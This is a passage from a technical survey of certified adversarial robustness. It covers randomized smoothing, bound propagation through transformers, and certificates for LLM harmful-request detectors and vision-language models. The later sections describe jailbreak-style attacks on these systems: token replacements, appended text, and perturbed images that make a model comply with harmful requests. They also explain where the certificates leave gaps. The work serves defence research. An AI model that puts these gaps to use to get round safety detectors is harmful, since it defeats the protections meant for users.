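| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros follow from the sample limit. With 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, no certified radius can exceed 3.20σ, which is 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second. A radius close to the limit requires an almost unanimous vote. For example, certifying a radius of 3 at σ = 1 requires that at most three of the 10,000 copies receive a different answer.

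Without noise, BEiT large classifies 88.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Smoothing therefore lowers accuracy by about 6 points at the lowest noise level and almost 29 at the highest. At radius 3, networks trained specifically for smoothing did better, with certified accuracies of up to 23.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues suggest that on very noisy images even a single denoising step can add features of the wrong class.

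The reported running time is 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32 on an A100 GPU. A certificate takes about four hours if this is the time for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a batch of 32.

### Recent results and the largest smoothed classifier

The denoised image differs from the original by the error in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, multiplied by √((1 − α)/α). This factor increases with σ, so the images the classifier receives become less familiar as the noise grows. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on such images. For each training photograph, they drew random noise, adjusted it in the direction that most increased the classifier's error after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting denoised image.

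Another study used the same diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues with a smaller classifier of 87 million parameters. Its method reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 74 per cent at radius 0.5, 64 per cent at radius 1, 40 per cent at radius 2 and 29 per cent at radius 3. Ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images gave 59 per cent at radius 1. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain because these figures come from only 100 photographs, which gives the 64 per cent a standard error of nearly 5 points.

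*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) changes the denoising process. The method consults the original photograph, with noise added each time, at many denoising steps, and it limits the total information taken so that the usual radius formula still holds. On 250 ImageNet photographs at σ = 2, a version with five votes per sample labelled 32.0 per cent correctly without abstaining, compared with 26.8 per cent for the single-step method. At σ = 1 it was slightly worse, at 60.4 per cent against 62.0. Shpilevskiy and colleagues give no certified accuracies at positive radii, and they write that smoothing can still certify robustness only to small attacks.

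The next table compares smoothing with the best deterministic result on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1. In each row, the ordinary and certified accuracies are for the same network at the same noise level.

| Source | Parameters | Guarantee | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | About 25 million | Probabilistic | 57% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 857 million | Probabilistic | 77.1% | 54.3% |
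| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 639 million | Probabilistic | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues (LipNeXt, 2026) | 2 billion | Deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two smoothed classifiers that use a diffusion model certify two to three times as many photographs as LipNeXt. The sampling error of the 2025 result is far too small to explain this difference. The certificates' failure probability doesn't explain it either, because at most about one in 1,000 certificates should be false.

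Smoothing also leads at the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), where LipNeXt certifies 41.2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1 per cent at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 71.1 per cent at 36/255, because a certificate at one radius also covers every smaller radius.

Part of the advantage could come from training data, since BEiT large learned from more images than LipNeXt. But the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues used no extra data and had about one-eightieth of LipNeXt's parameters, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 was still 15 points higher.

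Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that data is not the main reason. Carlini and colleagues tested a classifier and a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, and after fine-tuning the pair certified 63.8 per cent of images at radius 0.5. Hu and colleagues' best reported LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, with 512 million parameters and generated training images, certified 55.8 per cent at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42). At 36/255 (0.14), LipNeXt certified 81.7 per cent, close to the 79.3 per cent that smoothing with a larger pretrained classifier achieved at radius 0.25.

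A likelier explanation is that a Lipschitz network must keep its constant small at every layer, while smoothing lets the base classifier use whatever features work best. Smoothing requires much more computation at inference, however, because these smoothed classifiers need 10,000 forward passes for a prediction with its certificate, while LipNeXt needs one.

The combined network of Carlini and colleagues, with 857 million parameters, is the largest in these smoothing experiments. Shpilevskiy and colleagues used the same two models in 2025, and Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier. LipNeXt is more than twice as large as the combined network, even though smoothing has no built-in size limit. Kimi K3's total parameter count is about 3,300 times that of the combined network, and its active parameter count is about 120 times as large.

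Smoothing a larger image model would require no new mathematics, but a larger classifier alone may help little. When Hedayatnia and colleagues tested the method of Carlini and colleagues without fine-tuning, its certified accuracy at radius 1 was 54 per cent, close to the original 54.3 per cent. If they used their own 87-million-parameter classifier for this test, the original classifier's extra 218 million parameters made almost no difference. A better denoiser might help more, since the classifier can use only the information that survives denoising.

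### The dimension barrier

All of these radii are in the L2 norm. Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees in the L-infinity norm, and three papers from 2020 explain why. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, start from the Gaussian certificate. An L-infinity change of ε can alter all d input values by ε, which gives it an L2 length of ε√d. An L2 radius R therefore guarantees only

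L-infinity radius = R/√d = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d.

Kumar and colleagues prove that other kinds of noise cannot avoid this loss if each value receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. For a given σ and given class probabilities, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Some distributions are worse than Gaussian noise. With uniform noise between −b and b, for example, the L-infinity radius is always below 2b/d.

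Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the input values. Independent noise partly cancels when the values are added, so the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by εd, which is ε√d/σ standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 1.1 standard deviations on a CIFAR image and 7.8 on a full-size photograph. The shift therefore grows relative to the noise as the image gets larger, and a certificate that must hold for every base classifier has to allow for one that responds to this shift.

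*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated across pixels. Certifying a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier with a given lead in the vote requires noise whose variance grows at least in proportion to d for 99 per cent of the input values. A full-size photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so it needs 49 times the variance, or seven times the standard deviation. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

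*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar limit by a different argument. A method that uses only how often each label is predicted under noise cannot achieve useful certified accuracy at L-infinity radii above the order of 1/√d when the input dimension d is large.

This problem is severe at a radius of 8/255, which is common in work on CIFAR-10. On a CIFAR image, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 1.74. Since 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, σ must be at least 0.46. On a full-size photograph, the same change has an L2 length of 12.2, so σ must be at least 3.2. The standard deviation of the noise would then be more than three times the full range of a colour value. In the experiments by Shpilevskiy and colleagues, accuracy is already down to between 26 and 32 per cent at σ = 2.

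At an L-infinity radius of 1/255, smoothing remains competitive with deterministic methods. A perturbation of that size on a full-size photograph can have an L2 length of up to 1.52, so the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues lies between 38.1 per cent, their result at an L2 radius of 1.5, and 29.5 per cent, their result at 2. De Palma's interval-trained network certifies 14.12 per cent at the same L-infinity radius on photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, although it does so with a proof. Deterministic methods do better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where SortNet certifies 40.39 per cent. The equivalent L2 radius is 1.74, and Carlini and colleagues must certify no more than 36.4 per cent there because that is their best result at a radius of 1.

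The barrier applies at a fixed σ, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. When a 56 by 56 image is enlarged to 224 by 224, each original pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so a classifier can cope with four times the σ. The L2 radius and √d both grow fourfold, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore does harm only when the task needs the extra detail, because averaging would remove it.

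One response is to reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposes doing this by leaving out features of little statistical importance, which an attacker could otherwise exploit. The method uses knowledge of the data as well as the vote counts.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an L2 version of the barrier, which caps the L2 radius at 5/√d times a length that depends on the noise distribution and the vote. For Gaussian noise in high dimensions, that length is close to σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the bound stays near 5σ. A larger input therefore does not by itself reduce the L2 radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify at a fixed σ.

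## Propagating bounds through transformers

The BEiT classifier that Carlini and colleagues smoothed is a transformer, but their certificate uses only its predictions on noisy images. Methods that compute bounds from a transformer's weights have been applied to much smaller models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model whose final output researchers have tried to certify this way. Part of the calculation for GPT-2 small relies on sampling instead of proof.

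### What attention adds

A transformer represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and ordinary neurons then process each token separately. A head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token. The score between tokens i and j is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d,

where d is the length of the query vector. The softmax turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

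a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₗ exp(s_il).

The head's output for token i is the average of all the values v_j with these weights.

Attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other twice, first the query by the key and then the attention weight by the value, whereas dense and convolutional layers multiply them only by fixed weights. Linear bounds fit products of two uncertain quantities poorly. If x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 0.9 and 1.1, any linear lower bound on xy is at least 0.1 too low at the centre. This minimum error is half the width of x's range multiplied by half the width of y's. Each attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products.

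Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from each token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. If the bounds allow a standard deviation close to zero, they also allow an enormous quotient. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that plain interval bounds reach a width of about 10¹⁵ after this step. These bounds are far too wide, because before any learned rescaling, no entry in a normalised vector of d numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. In BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model with vectors of 128 numbers, this limit is 11.3.

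Perturbations also spread faster in a transformer than in a convolutional network, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. In GPT-2, every token attends to all earlier tokens, so within one layer a change to the first token can affect every token's activations.

Most of these verifiers perturb the embeddings rather than the words. The L-infinity radius ε limits how far each number in an embedding can move. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. A certificate at that radius therefore generally covers no text other than the original. Reaching the nearest different token would take a radius of roughly 0.03.

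### One attention score in numbers

Suppose queries and keys are single numbers. The query lies between 1 and 3, the key for the word "dog" between 0.9 and 1.1, and the key for "the" between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest way to bound an attention score is to multiply each end of the query's range by each end of the key's range and keep the smallest and largest products. The score for "dog" then lies between 0.9 and 3.3, and the score for "the" between 0.4 and 1.8. In GPT-2, where each query and key has 64 numbers, a verifier would bound all 64 products this way, add up the bounds and divide by √64, or 8.

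These ranges overlap, so they don't show which word receives more attention. If the text contains only these two words, the attention weight on "dog" depends on the difference between the scores. The separate ranges allow a difference between −0.9 and 2.9, which gives a weight between 0.29 and 0.95.

However, both scores use the same query, so their difference is the query times the difference between the keys. That product lies between 1 × 0.3 and 3 × 0.7, which gives a weight on "dog" between 0.57 and 0.89. A verifier that tracks the shared query can therefore prove that "dog" always receives more attention.

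The verifier must then bound how the attention weights affect the output. Suppose three tokens contribute −1, 0 and 2 to the correct class's lead, and each attention score can be between −0.5 and 0.5. Each weight then lies between 0.155 and 0.576. Taking the worst value of each weight separately gives a lead of −0.27, but no scores in that range produce it. The true minimum is −0.15, which occurs when the first score is 0.5 and the other two are −0.5.

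*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that the minimum can always be reached by sorting the tokens by their contribution, then setting the scores of the most harmful tokens to the top of their ranges and the rest to the bottom. With n tokens, this leaves n + 1 cases to check instead of 2ⁿ. The paper also proves that no method can give a tighter bound using only the separate score ranges and the contributions. Any further improvement has to use dependencies between the scores, such as those created by the shared query.

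### Why the product is harder than the softmax

Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that an attention head is hard to certify because it multiplies the query by keys. If the query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem, which is to split a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

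Approximating the output bounds is also hard. For heads whose score can vary by between 1.12 and 2, Ataei shows that no fast algorithm can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its full range unless P = NP.

The problem becomes much easier when the query is fixed. Computing the exact worst case for a head of GPT-2 small then takes a median of 0.13 seconds. Exact answers are also possible when each token may be replaced only by words from a given list, even if the query changes. These results apply to a single head whose tokens vary independently. Tokens in later layers of a real model don't vary independently, because attention has already mixed them.

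Ataei also explains that methods such as CROWN are loose on transformers because they bound each operation separately, and so add up worst cases that cannot occur together. The simplest example is layer normalisation. If a token's vector of 768 numbers can move by an L2 distance of up to ρ, the quadratic part of the change in its variance is at most ρ²/768. Bounding the squares one at a time gives a figure 767 times as large, because it assumes that every coordinate can change by its maximum at once.

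Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-2, where CROWN did worse than intervals. In the second layer at radius 0.001, CROWN proved that the most-attended token stays the same in 0.2 per cent of cases, while intervals proved it in 26.9 per cent. Their interval method combines the query and key matrices before taking bounds, so terms from the 64 products can cancel. CROWN bounds each product first and loses this cancellation.

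### From small classifiers to single heads of GPT-2

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. It applied linear bounds to sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, and allowed the embeddings of one or two words to change. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) extended this to 12 layers using zonotopes, which describe each number as a centre plus multiples of shared variables. Its models were much smaller than commercial ones of the same depth. Both papers mainly reported average certified radii, not the share of sentences certified at a fixed radius.

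Later models in this line remained small. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 verifier, *Towards Formally Verifying LLMs*, that handled models with up to ten layers but far fewer than a million parameters. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP, which classify CIFAR-10 images, have about 75,000 parameters, and the competition's VGG-16 has roughly 1,800 times as many.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested their softmax bound on image transformers with a single attention layer. One distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and divides each image into 16 tokens. At an L-infinity radius of 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3 per cent of the correctly classified images, and the new bound certified 77.8 per cent. With 49 smaller tokens per image, CROWN certified 46.5 per cent and the new bound 92.5 per cent. On all ten digits, the 16-token model reached only 1.2 per cent at the same radius.

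Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested networks with ordinary neurons after the attention layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images, one such network classified 70.8 per cent of images correctly. At a radius of 0.02, CROWN alone certified 5.6 per cent, and CROWN combined with the new bound certified 14.0 per cent. The network's tokens are vectors of 32 numbers, so in a standard layout the whole block has only about 8,000 weights. Unlike language models, none of these models uses layer normalisation across several layers.

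Ataei worked with a real language model, GPT-2 small, but certified one attention head at a time. He bounded the output of each of its 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) along one direction. For each bound, he allowed the vectors for the 5, 9 or 13 tokens that the head reads at a given position to move by a small fraction of their L2 norm.

His certificate puts the products of attention weights and token changes into a matrix of variables, constrained by conditions that every real input satisfies. An optimiser then finds the largest output those conditions allow. This preserves the link between a head's attention weights and the tokens they multiply. For small perturbations, halving the radius quarters the certificate's error but only halves the error of a simpler certificate that ignores this link.

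When tokens could move by up to 0.1 per cent of their length, the certificate overstated the worst case by a median of 0.9 per cent of the output's range of motion, compared with 20.5 per cent for the simpler certificate. At 1 per cent, the errors were 13.5 and 32.2 per cent, and the upper bound on a head's most uncertain attention weight was typically about 14 times the lower bound. Ataei's certificate was tighter than CROWN on every head, usually by a factor of 4 to 20.

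These figures measure the accuracy of bounds, not the share of texts on which the model is robust. The certificates for individual heads also don't combine into one for the whole model. Ataei perturbs the tokens at each head's input, whereas a perturbation at the model's input would pass through the earlier layers and change before reaching each head.

Computation time grows quickly with the length of the text. Certifying one head took a median of 22 seconds with 5 tokens and 382 seconds with 13. With 13 tokens, certifying all 144 heads for one direction would take about 15 hours. The matrix has about 193 rows per token, so with 1,000 tokens it would have 193,000 rows and need about 300 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Ataei proposes a weaker version whose size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

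### Whole language models, with a sampled error term

Zhang and colleagues report results for the final output of two language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2 small. They represent the possible values of each number as a polynomial in shared variables. The product of a query and a key is then another polynomial, which they can compute exactly.

Repeating this through many layers creates too many terms. On a four-layer test model, the share of cases certified fell to zero by the last layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace all the layers before the point of interest with a linear approximation around the original input x₀:

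f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + error.

J is the matrix of derivatives at x₀, and δ is the perturbation. A proof needs an upper limit on the error for every permitted δ, and that limit depends on how much the derivatives can change within the set. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the derivatives at 30 sampled points, take the largest change they find, and enlarge it by a safety factor.

For the full vocabulary of GPT-2, they also use 20 samples to estimate how far the model's last hidden vector can move. They initially multiplied this estimate by 1.5, but raised the factor to 2 after attacks changed the predicted token for two certified prompts. Attacks found no further false certificates for the final outputs in 450 combinations of text and radius.

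This is evidence that false certificates are uncommon, but the result is neither a deterministic certificate nor a probabilistic one with a stated chance of being false. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sampled error is safe because it is smaller than a guaranteed limit calculated from Lipschitz constants, but a number below that limit can also be below the true error. Using the guaranteed limit would give a proof, but on the four-layer test model that limit was 75 to 2,000 times as large as the sampled error.

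The next table compares their results with Rezazadeh and Davoodi's result for the Fashion-MNIST network described above. All radii are in the L-infinity norm. The image row gives certified accuracy, with a radius on pixel values. The other rows give the share of cases in which the output or the most-attended token stayed the same, with radii on embeddings.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Perturbed input | Radius | Part certified | Success rate | Source |
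|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer | 1 | About 8,000 in the block | All pixels | 0.02 | Whole model | 14.0% | Rezazadeh and Davoodi |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 4.4 million | 8 tokens | 0.002 | Whole model, sampled error | 95% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 124 million | 8 tokens | 0.001 | Whole model, sampled error | 92% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 124 million | 8 tokens | 0.002 | Whole model, sampled error | 40% | Zhang and colleagues |
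| GPT-2 small | 12 | 124 million | 8 tokens | 0.001 | Attention in layer 2, sampled error | 47.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 355 million | 8 tokens | 0.0005 | Attention in layer 2, sampled error | 41.1% | Zhang and colleagues |

BERT-tiny only had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, while GPT-2 chose the next token from a vocabulary of 50,257. At radius 0.002, 90 per cent of GPT-2's 50 prompts withstood attack, so most of the drop to 40 per cent comes from loose bounds. Most of that looseness comes from the estimate for all tokens outside the 20 most likely. Among those 20 alone, the leading token stayed ahead for 90 per cent of the prompts.

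The second-layer test is harder than the final-output test because it needs bounds on thousands of internal numbers instead of a few logits. With eight tokens, GPT-2 small has 6,144 input numbers and GPT-2 medium has 8,192. Zhang and colleagues keep 128 columns of J for each model and absorb the rest into the error. On GPT-2 medium, attacks failed to change the most-attended token in 90.9 per cent of cases, more than twice the certified share. Each text took about 45 minutes.

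The first layer has no sampled error, but one result there raises doubts about the certificates. At radius 0.005, Zhang and colleagues certified in 85.4 per cent of cases that a head's most-attended token keeps at least a fifth of the attention, but only 44.8 per cent of cases withstood attack. No attack can succeed where a certificate is valid, so either many of these certificates are false or the two percentages measure different things.

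The main purpose of this work is to check claims about how language models work internally. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to an earlier mention of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small perturbations could change the token each head attends to most. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified that this token stays the same for all 60 prompts in one head, but for only one prompt in the other. These certificates apply to a mechanism inside the model and don't guarantee anything about its answer.

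Kimi K3 has about 22,600 times as many total parameters as GPT-2 small. A 1,000-token prompt is 125 times as long as the texts in these tests.

### The 400-terabyte matrix

Linear bound propagation becomes impractical for a large transformer well before it reaches the length of a full context. Consider a 1,000-token prompt and a layer with 10,000 neurons per token. The layer has 1,000 × 10,000, or 10⁷, neuron values. Linear bounds from every neuron of one such layer to every neuron of another need

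10⁷ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁴ coefficients,

which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. A weight matrix between the two layers has only 10⁸ entries and takes up 400 megabytes, because the model applies the same weights to every token. The coefficient matrix is a million times larger because it has a separate block for every pair of tokens. In a model like GPT-2, where tokens read only from earlier ones, nearly half of these blocks are zero, but that still leaves about 200 terabytes.

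Tensor parallelism, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested on two GPUs, could divide the matrix among many machines, but storing all 400 terabytes would take 5,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Their version also loosens the bounds in deep networks.

A verifier could instead process the matrix in batches of rows. Each row has 10⁷ coefficients and takes up 40 megabytes, so a batch of 1,000 rows needs 40 gigabytes. Processing the 10,000 batches one after another saves memory but not computation. Carrying one row back through the weight matrix takes about 10¹¹ multiplications, as many as an ordinary pass of the whole prompt through that matrix, so carrying back all 10⁷ rows takes about 10¹⁸ multiplications.

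Verifiers for ReLU networks can avoid approximating stable neurons, which are already linear. Many transformers instead use smooth functions such as the GELU, which is never exactly linear over a range of inputs, so nearly every neuron whose input can vary needs an approximation.

### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz certificate would avoid the coefficient matrices if developers could train a useful transformer with a small enough constant. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, but the usual bounds are still large because they multiply from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues calculated bounds of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 for the layers of their four-layer test model, whose tokens have only eight numbers each. The product is about 57,000, so a lead of 1 between two logits would certify an L2 radius of only about 0.00001.

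Newhouse and colleagues capped the norms of transformers' weight matrices throughout training (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, 2025). A model with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60 per cent of characters in a collection of Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21 per cent of tokens, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model of similar size.

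Newhouse and colleagues could match the ordinary model's accuracy only by relaxing the limits on the weights, which raised the Lipschitz bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate has to use the proven bound. For any realistic gap between two tokens' scores, the certified radius would be far below 10⁻⁴⁵, roughly the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. LipNeXt, which leaves out attention, has about 14 times as many parameters as this model and still certifies a radius of 1 for some photographs.

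## Certificates that query a language model without analysing its weights

Bounds propagated through every layer of a transformer get looser with depth. A certifier can avoid analysing the layers by querying the model and using only its outputs. The number of parameters then affects how much compute each query takes but not the mathematics of the certificate, as with smoothed image classifiers.

The drawback is a narrower guarantee, because a finite set of answers does not determine how a model behaves on other inputs unless something links those inputs to the ones tested. Randomized smoothing provides that link, but only for the vote over the model's answers to noisy inputs. Another approach certifies the unmodified model's behaviour, but only on one exact prompt, with no perturbation.

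*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) smooths a detector of harmful requests over the tokens of the prompt. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) smooths a model that answers questions about images. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt obeys a rule.

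| Source | Largest model | What may change | What the certificate guarantees | Queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o (size not public) | About two tokens | The smoothed detector still flags the prompt | 1,000,000 detector calls |
| Seferis and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | The image, within an L2 radius | Most answers to noisy images stay harmless | Up to 10,000 answers |
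| Wadhwa and colleagues | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Nothing | Bounds on the probability of obeying the rule | Up to 2,500 forward passes |

Llama 3.3 has about 560 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many total parameters as Llama 3.3, but only 1.5 times as many active parameters.

### Smoothing over tokens

Gaussian noise can change a colour value slightly, but tokens are discrete, so Chen and colleagues replace them at random instead. With probability β, one version of the method replaces each token with a blank mask, and the other replaces it with a random token from the vocabulary. A detector labels each altered copy of the prompt as harmful or harmless, and the smoothed detector's score is the share of copies labelled harmful. The detector is an ordinary language model instructed in its system prompt to classify the request instead of answering it.

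The guarantee for masking follows from a short argument. Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks happen to cover all d of them, and the altered prompt then looks exactly like the original. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − β^d, can receive a different label. If the original prompt has a score of p, the altered prompt therefore has a score of at least

p − (1 − β^d).

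The certificate holds if this is no lower than the threshold τ at which the smoothed detector flags a prompt.

With β = 0.1, the masks cover both of two given tokens in only 1 per cent of copies. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original, the guaranteed score after two changes is 0.01. The method therefore needs a very low threshold, and Chen and colleagues set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 46 copies in a million. No radius above four is possible at this threshold and noise level, because 0.1⁴ is above the threshold and 0.1⁵ is below it. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average radius fell to zero. For masking, this follows from the formula, because a single change lowers the guarantee to 0.1 at best and sampling error takes it slightly lower.

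A low threshold helps the detector catch harmful prompts, but it may also make it flag harmless ones. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from a standard benchmark and did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. The low threshold also means that clearing a prompt with any confidence would take tens of thousands of detector calls, because a prompt with a score of exactly τ would produce only one "harmful" label in about 22,000 copies.

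The experiments used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and a million noisy copies of each. Every certificate has a confidence of 99 per cent. With β = 0.1, the average certified radii were as follows:

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The radius counts only replaced tokens, so the certificate does not cover insertions or deletions. Adding one word at the start of a prompt moves every later token by one place, which counts as replacing nearly all of them. The certificate usually does not cover rewording or translating a request either.

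A radius of two is substantial for a short request, which may stop being harmful once someone replaces its few essential words. Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens carry the harmful meaning in each request. On average, an ideal detector should tolerate 2.12 replacements before the request might no longer be harmful. GPT-4o comes close to this limit, although the limit depends on the researchers' own judgments.

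The gap between the certified radius and its upper limit is larger for longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but Llama-3-8B's certified radius reached only 6.62 with random replacement at β = 0.25. They attribute most of the difference to noise that treats all tokens alike and therefore often removes the words that matter. At β = 0.1, masking gave a radius of 3.88, just under the maximum of four, so even a perfect detector could have improved it only slightly.

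Many attacks leave the request unchanged and add text after it. For this case, Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens fixed, added padding at the end and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With random replacement, Llama-3-8B's average radius was 6.41 at β = 0.25 and 11.47 at β = 0.5. These figures count replacements within the padded region, so they do not cover added text of arbitrary length. At β = 1 the radius becomes infinite, but only because the detector no longer receives any information from that region, so it would also ignore added words that change the meaning of the request.

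Attacks make the same kinds of defence look much more robust than the certificates do. The strongest attack, which had full access to the system, defeated nearly all the non-random defences that Chen and colleagues tested, but models with randomised defences still refused between 62 and 88 per cent of requests. Chen and colleagues doubt that these defences are so robust, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means. They suspect that the randomness mainly made good attacks harder to find.

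The same mathematics could in principle certify generated text, with a second program judging whether each response is safe. A low threshold would be useless here, because it would guarantee only that at least 0.005 per cent of responses are safe. Guaranteeing that most responses are safe after two replacements would require β² to be at least one half, which means masking about 71 per cent of the prompt. A model could seldom work out the question from what remained. Chen and colleagues describe this version but certify only detectors.

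### Turning generated answers into a vote

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. An attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Gaussian noise can be added to pixels, so smoothing over the image is a possible defence, but the model may word its answer differently for every noisy copy. If each wording counted as a separate class, the number of classes would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length, and no answer would win a majority.

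Seferis and colleagues solve this by having a second language model label each answer harmful or harmless. Together, the two models form a two-class classifier, so the Gaussian smoothing formula for image classifiers applies unchanged. Seferis and colleagues also propose two other ways to reduce answers to classes, which their experiments don't test. If a robot's controller has only a short list of possible commands, each command can be a class. For open questions, the second model could group answers that have the same meaning.

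For a fixed text prompt, the certificate guarantees that the second model would label most answers harmless for any change to the image within the L2 radius. Near the edge of the radius, almost half of the answers could still be harmful, so a system that shows its user just one answer has no guarantee that it is harmless.

The text prompt has to stay fixed because text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. Seferis and colleagues note that one could add noise to the embeddings, but they leave changes to characters and words for future work. The certificate therefore does not cover attacks that rewrite the question.

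The labelling model can also make mistakes. Suppose it mislabels a share e of answers, whatever their true class, and let p be the true share of harmless answers. The measured share is then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If e is 5 per cent and the measured share q is 90 per cent, the true share p is 94.4 per cent. Random errors like these move the measured share towards one half, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that using q in place of p is safe whenever e is below one half.

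This conclusion depends on errors being equally common in both directions. A labelling model that marks 30 per cent of harmful answers as harmless, and makes no errors on harmless ones, would label 60 per cent of answers harmless when only 43 per cent were. The certificate would still be correct about how the answers were labelled, but not about how many were actually harmless.

Each vote requires a full generated answer, so the number of samples determines whether the method is practical. Seferis and colleagues derive an approximation for the average radius from n samples, relative to the radius from unlimited samples:

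1 − 1.64z/√n.

Here z depends on the permitted failure probability and is 3.29 at the value they use, 0.001. The formula assumes that most votes are fairly one-sided. It predicts 46 per cent of the full radius with 100 samples, 83 per cent with 1,000 and 95 per cent with 10,000.

Tests on LLaVA 1.6, which has 7 billion parameters, agreed well with this. With noise of σ = 0.5, using 100 samples instead of 10,000 cut the average radius by about half and certified accuracy by about 15 per cent. The relationship also held for Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, whose votes were more one-sided.

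The noisy copies can run in parallel, which reduces the delay. On four A100 GPUs, generating up to about 50 answers took roughly as long as generating one, 1.6 seconds. A hundred took 2.8 seconds and a thousand took 38. A small trial can also make a full run unnecessary. For one harmful request, LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy images, so a handful of samples would have been enough to predict that certification would fail.

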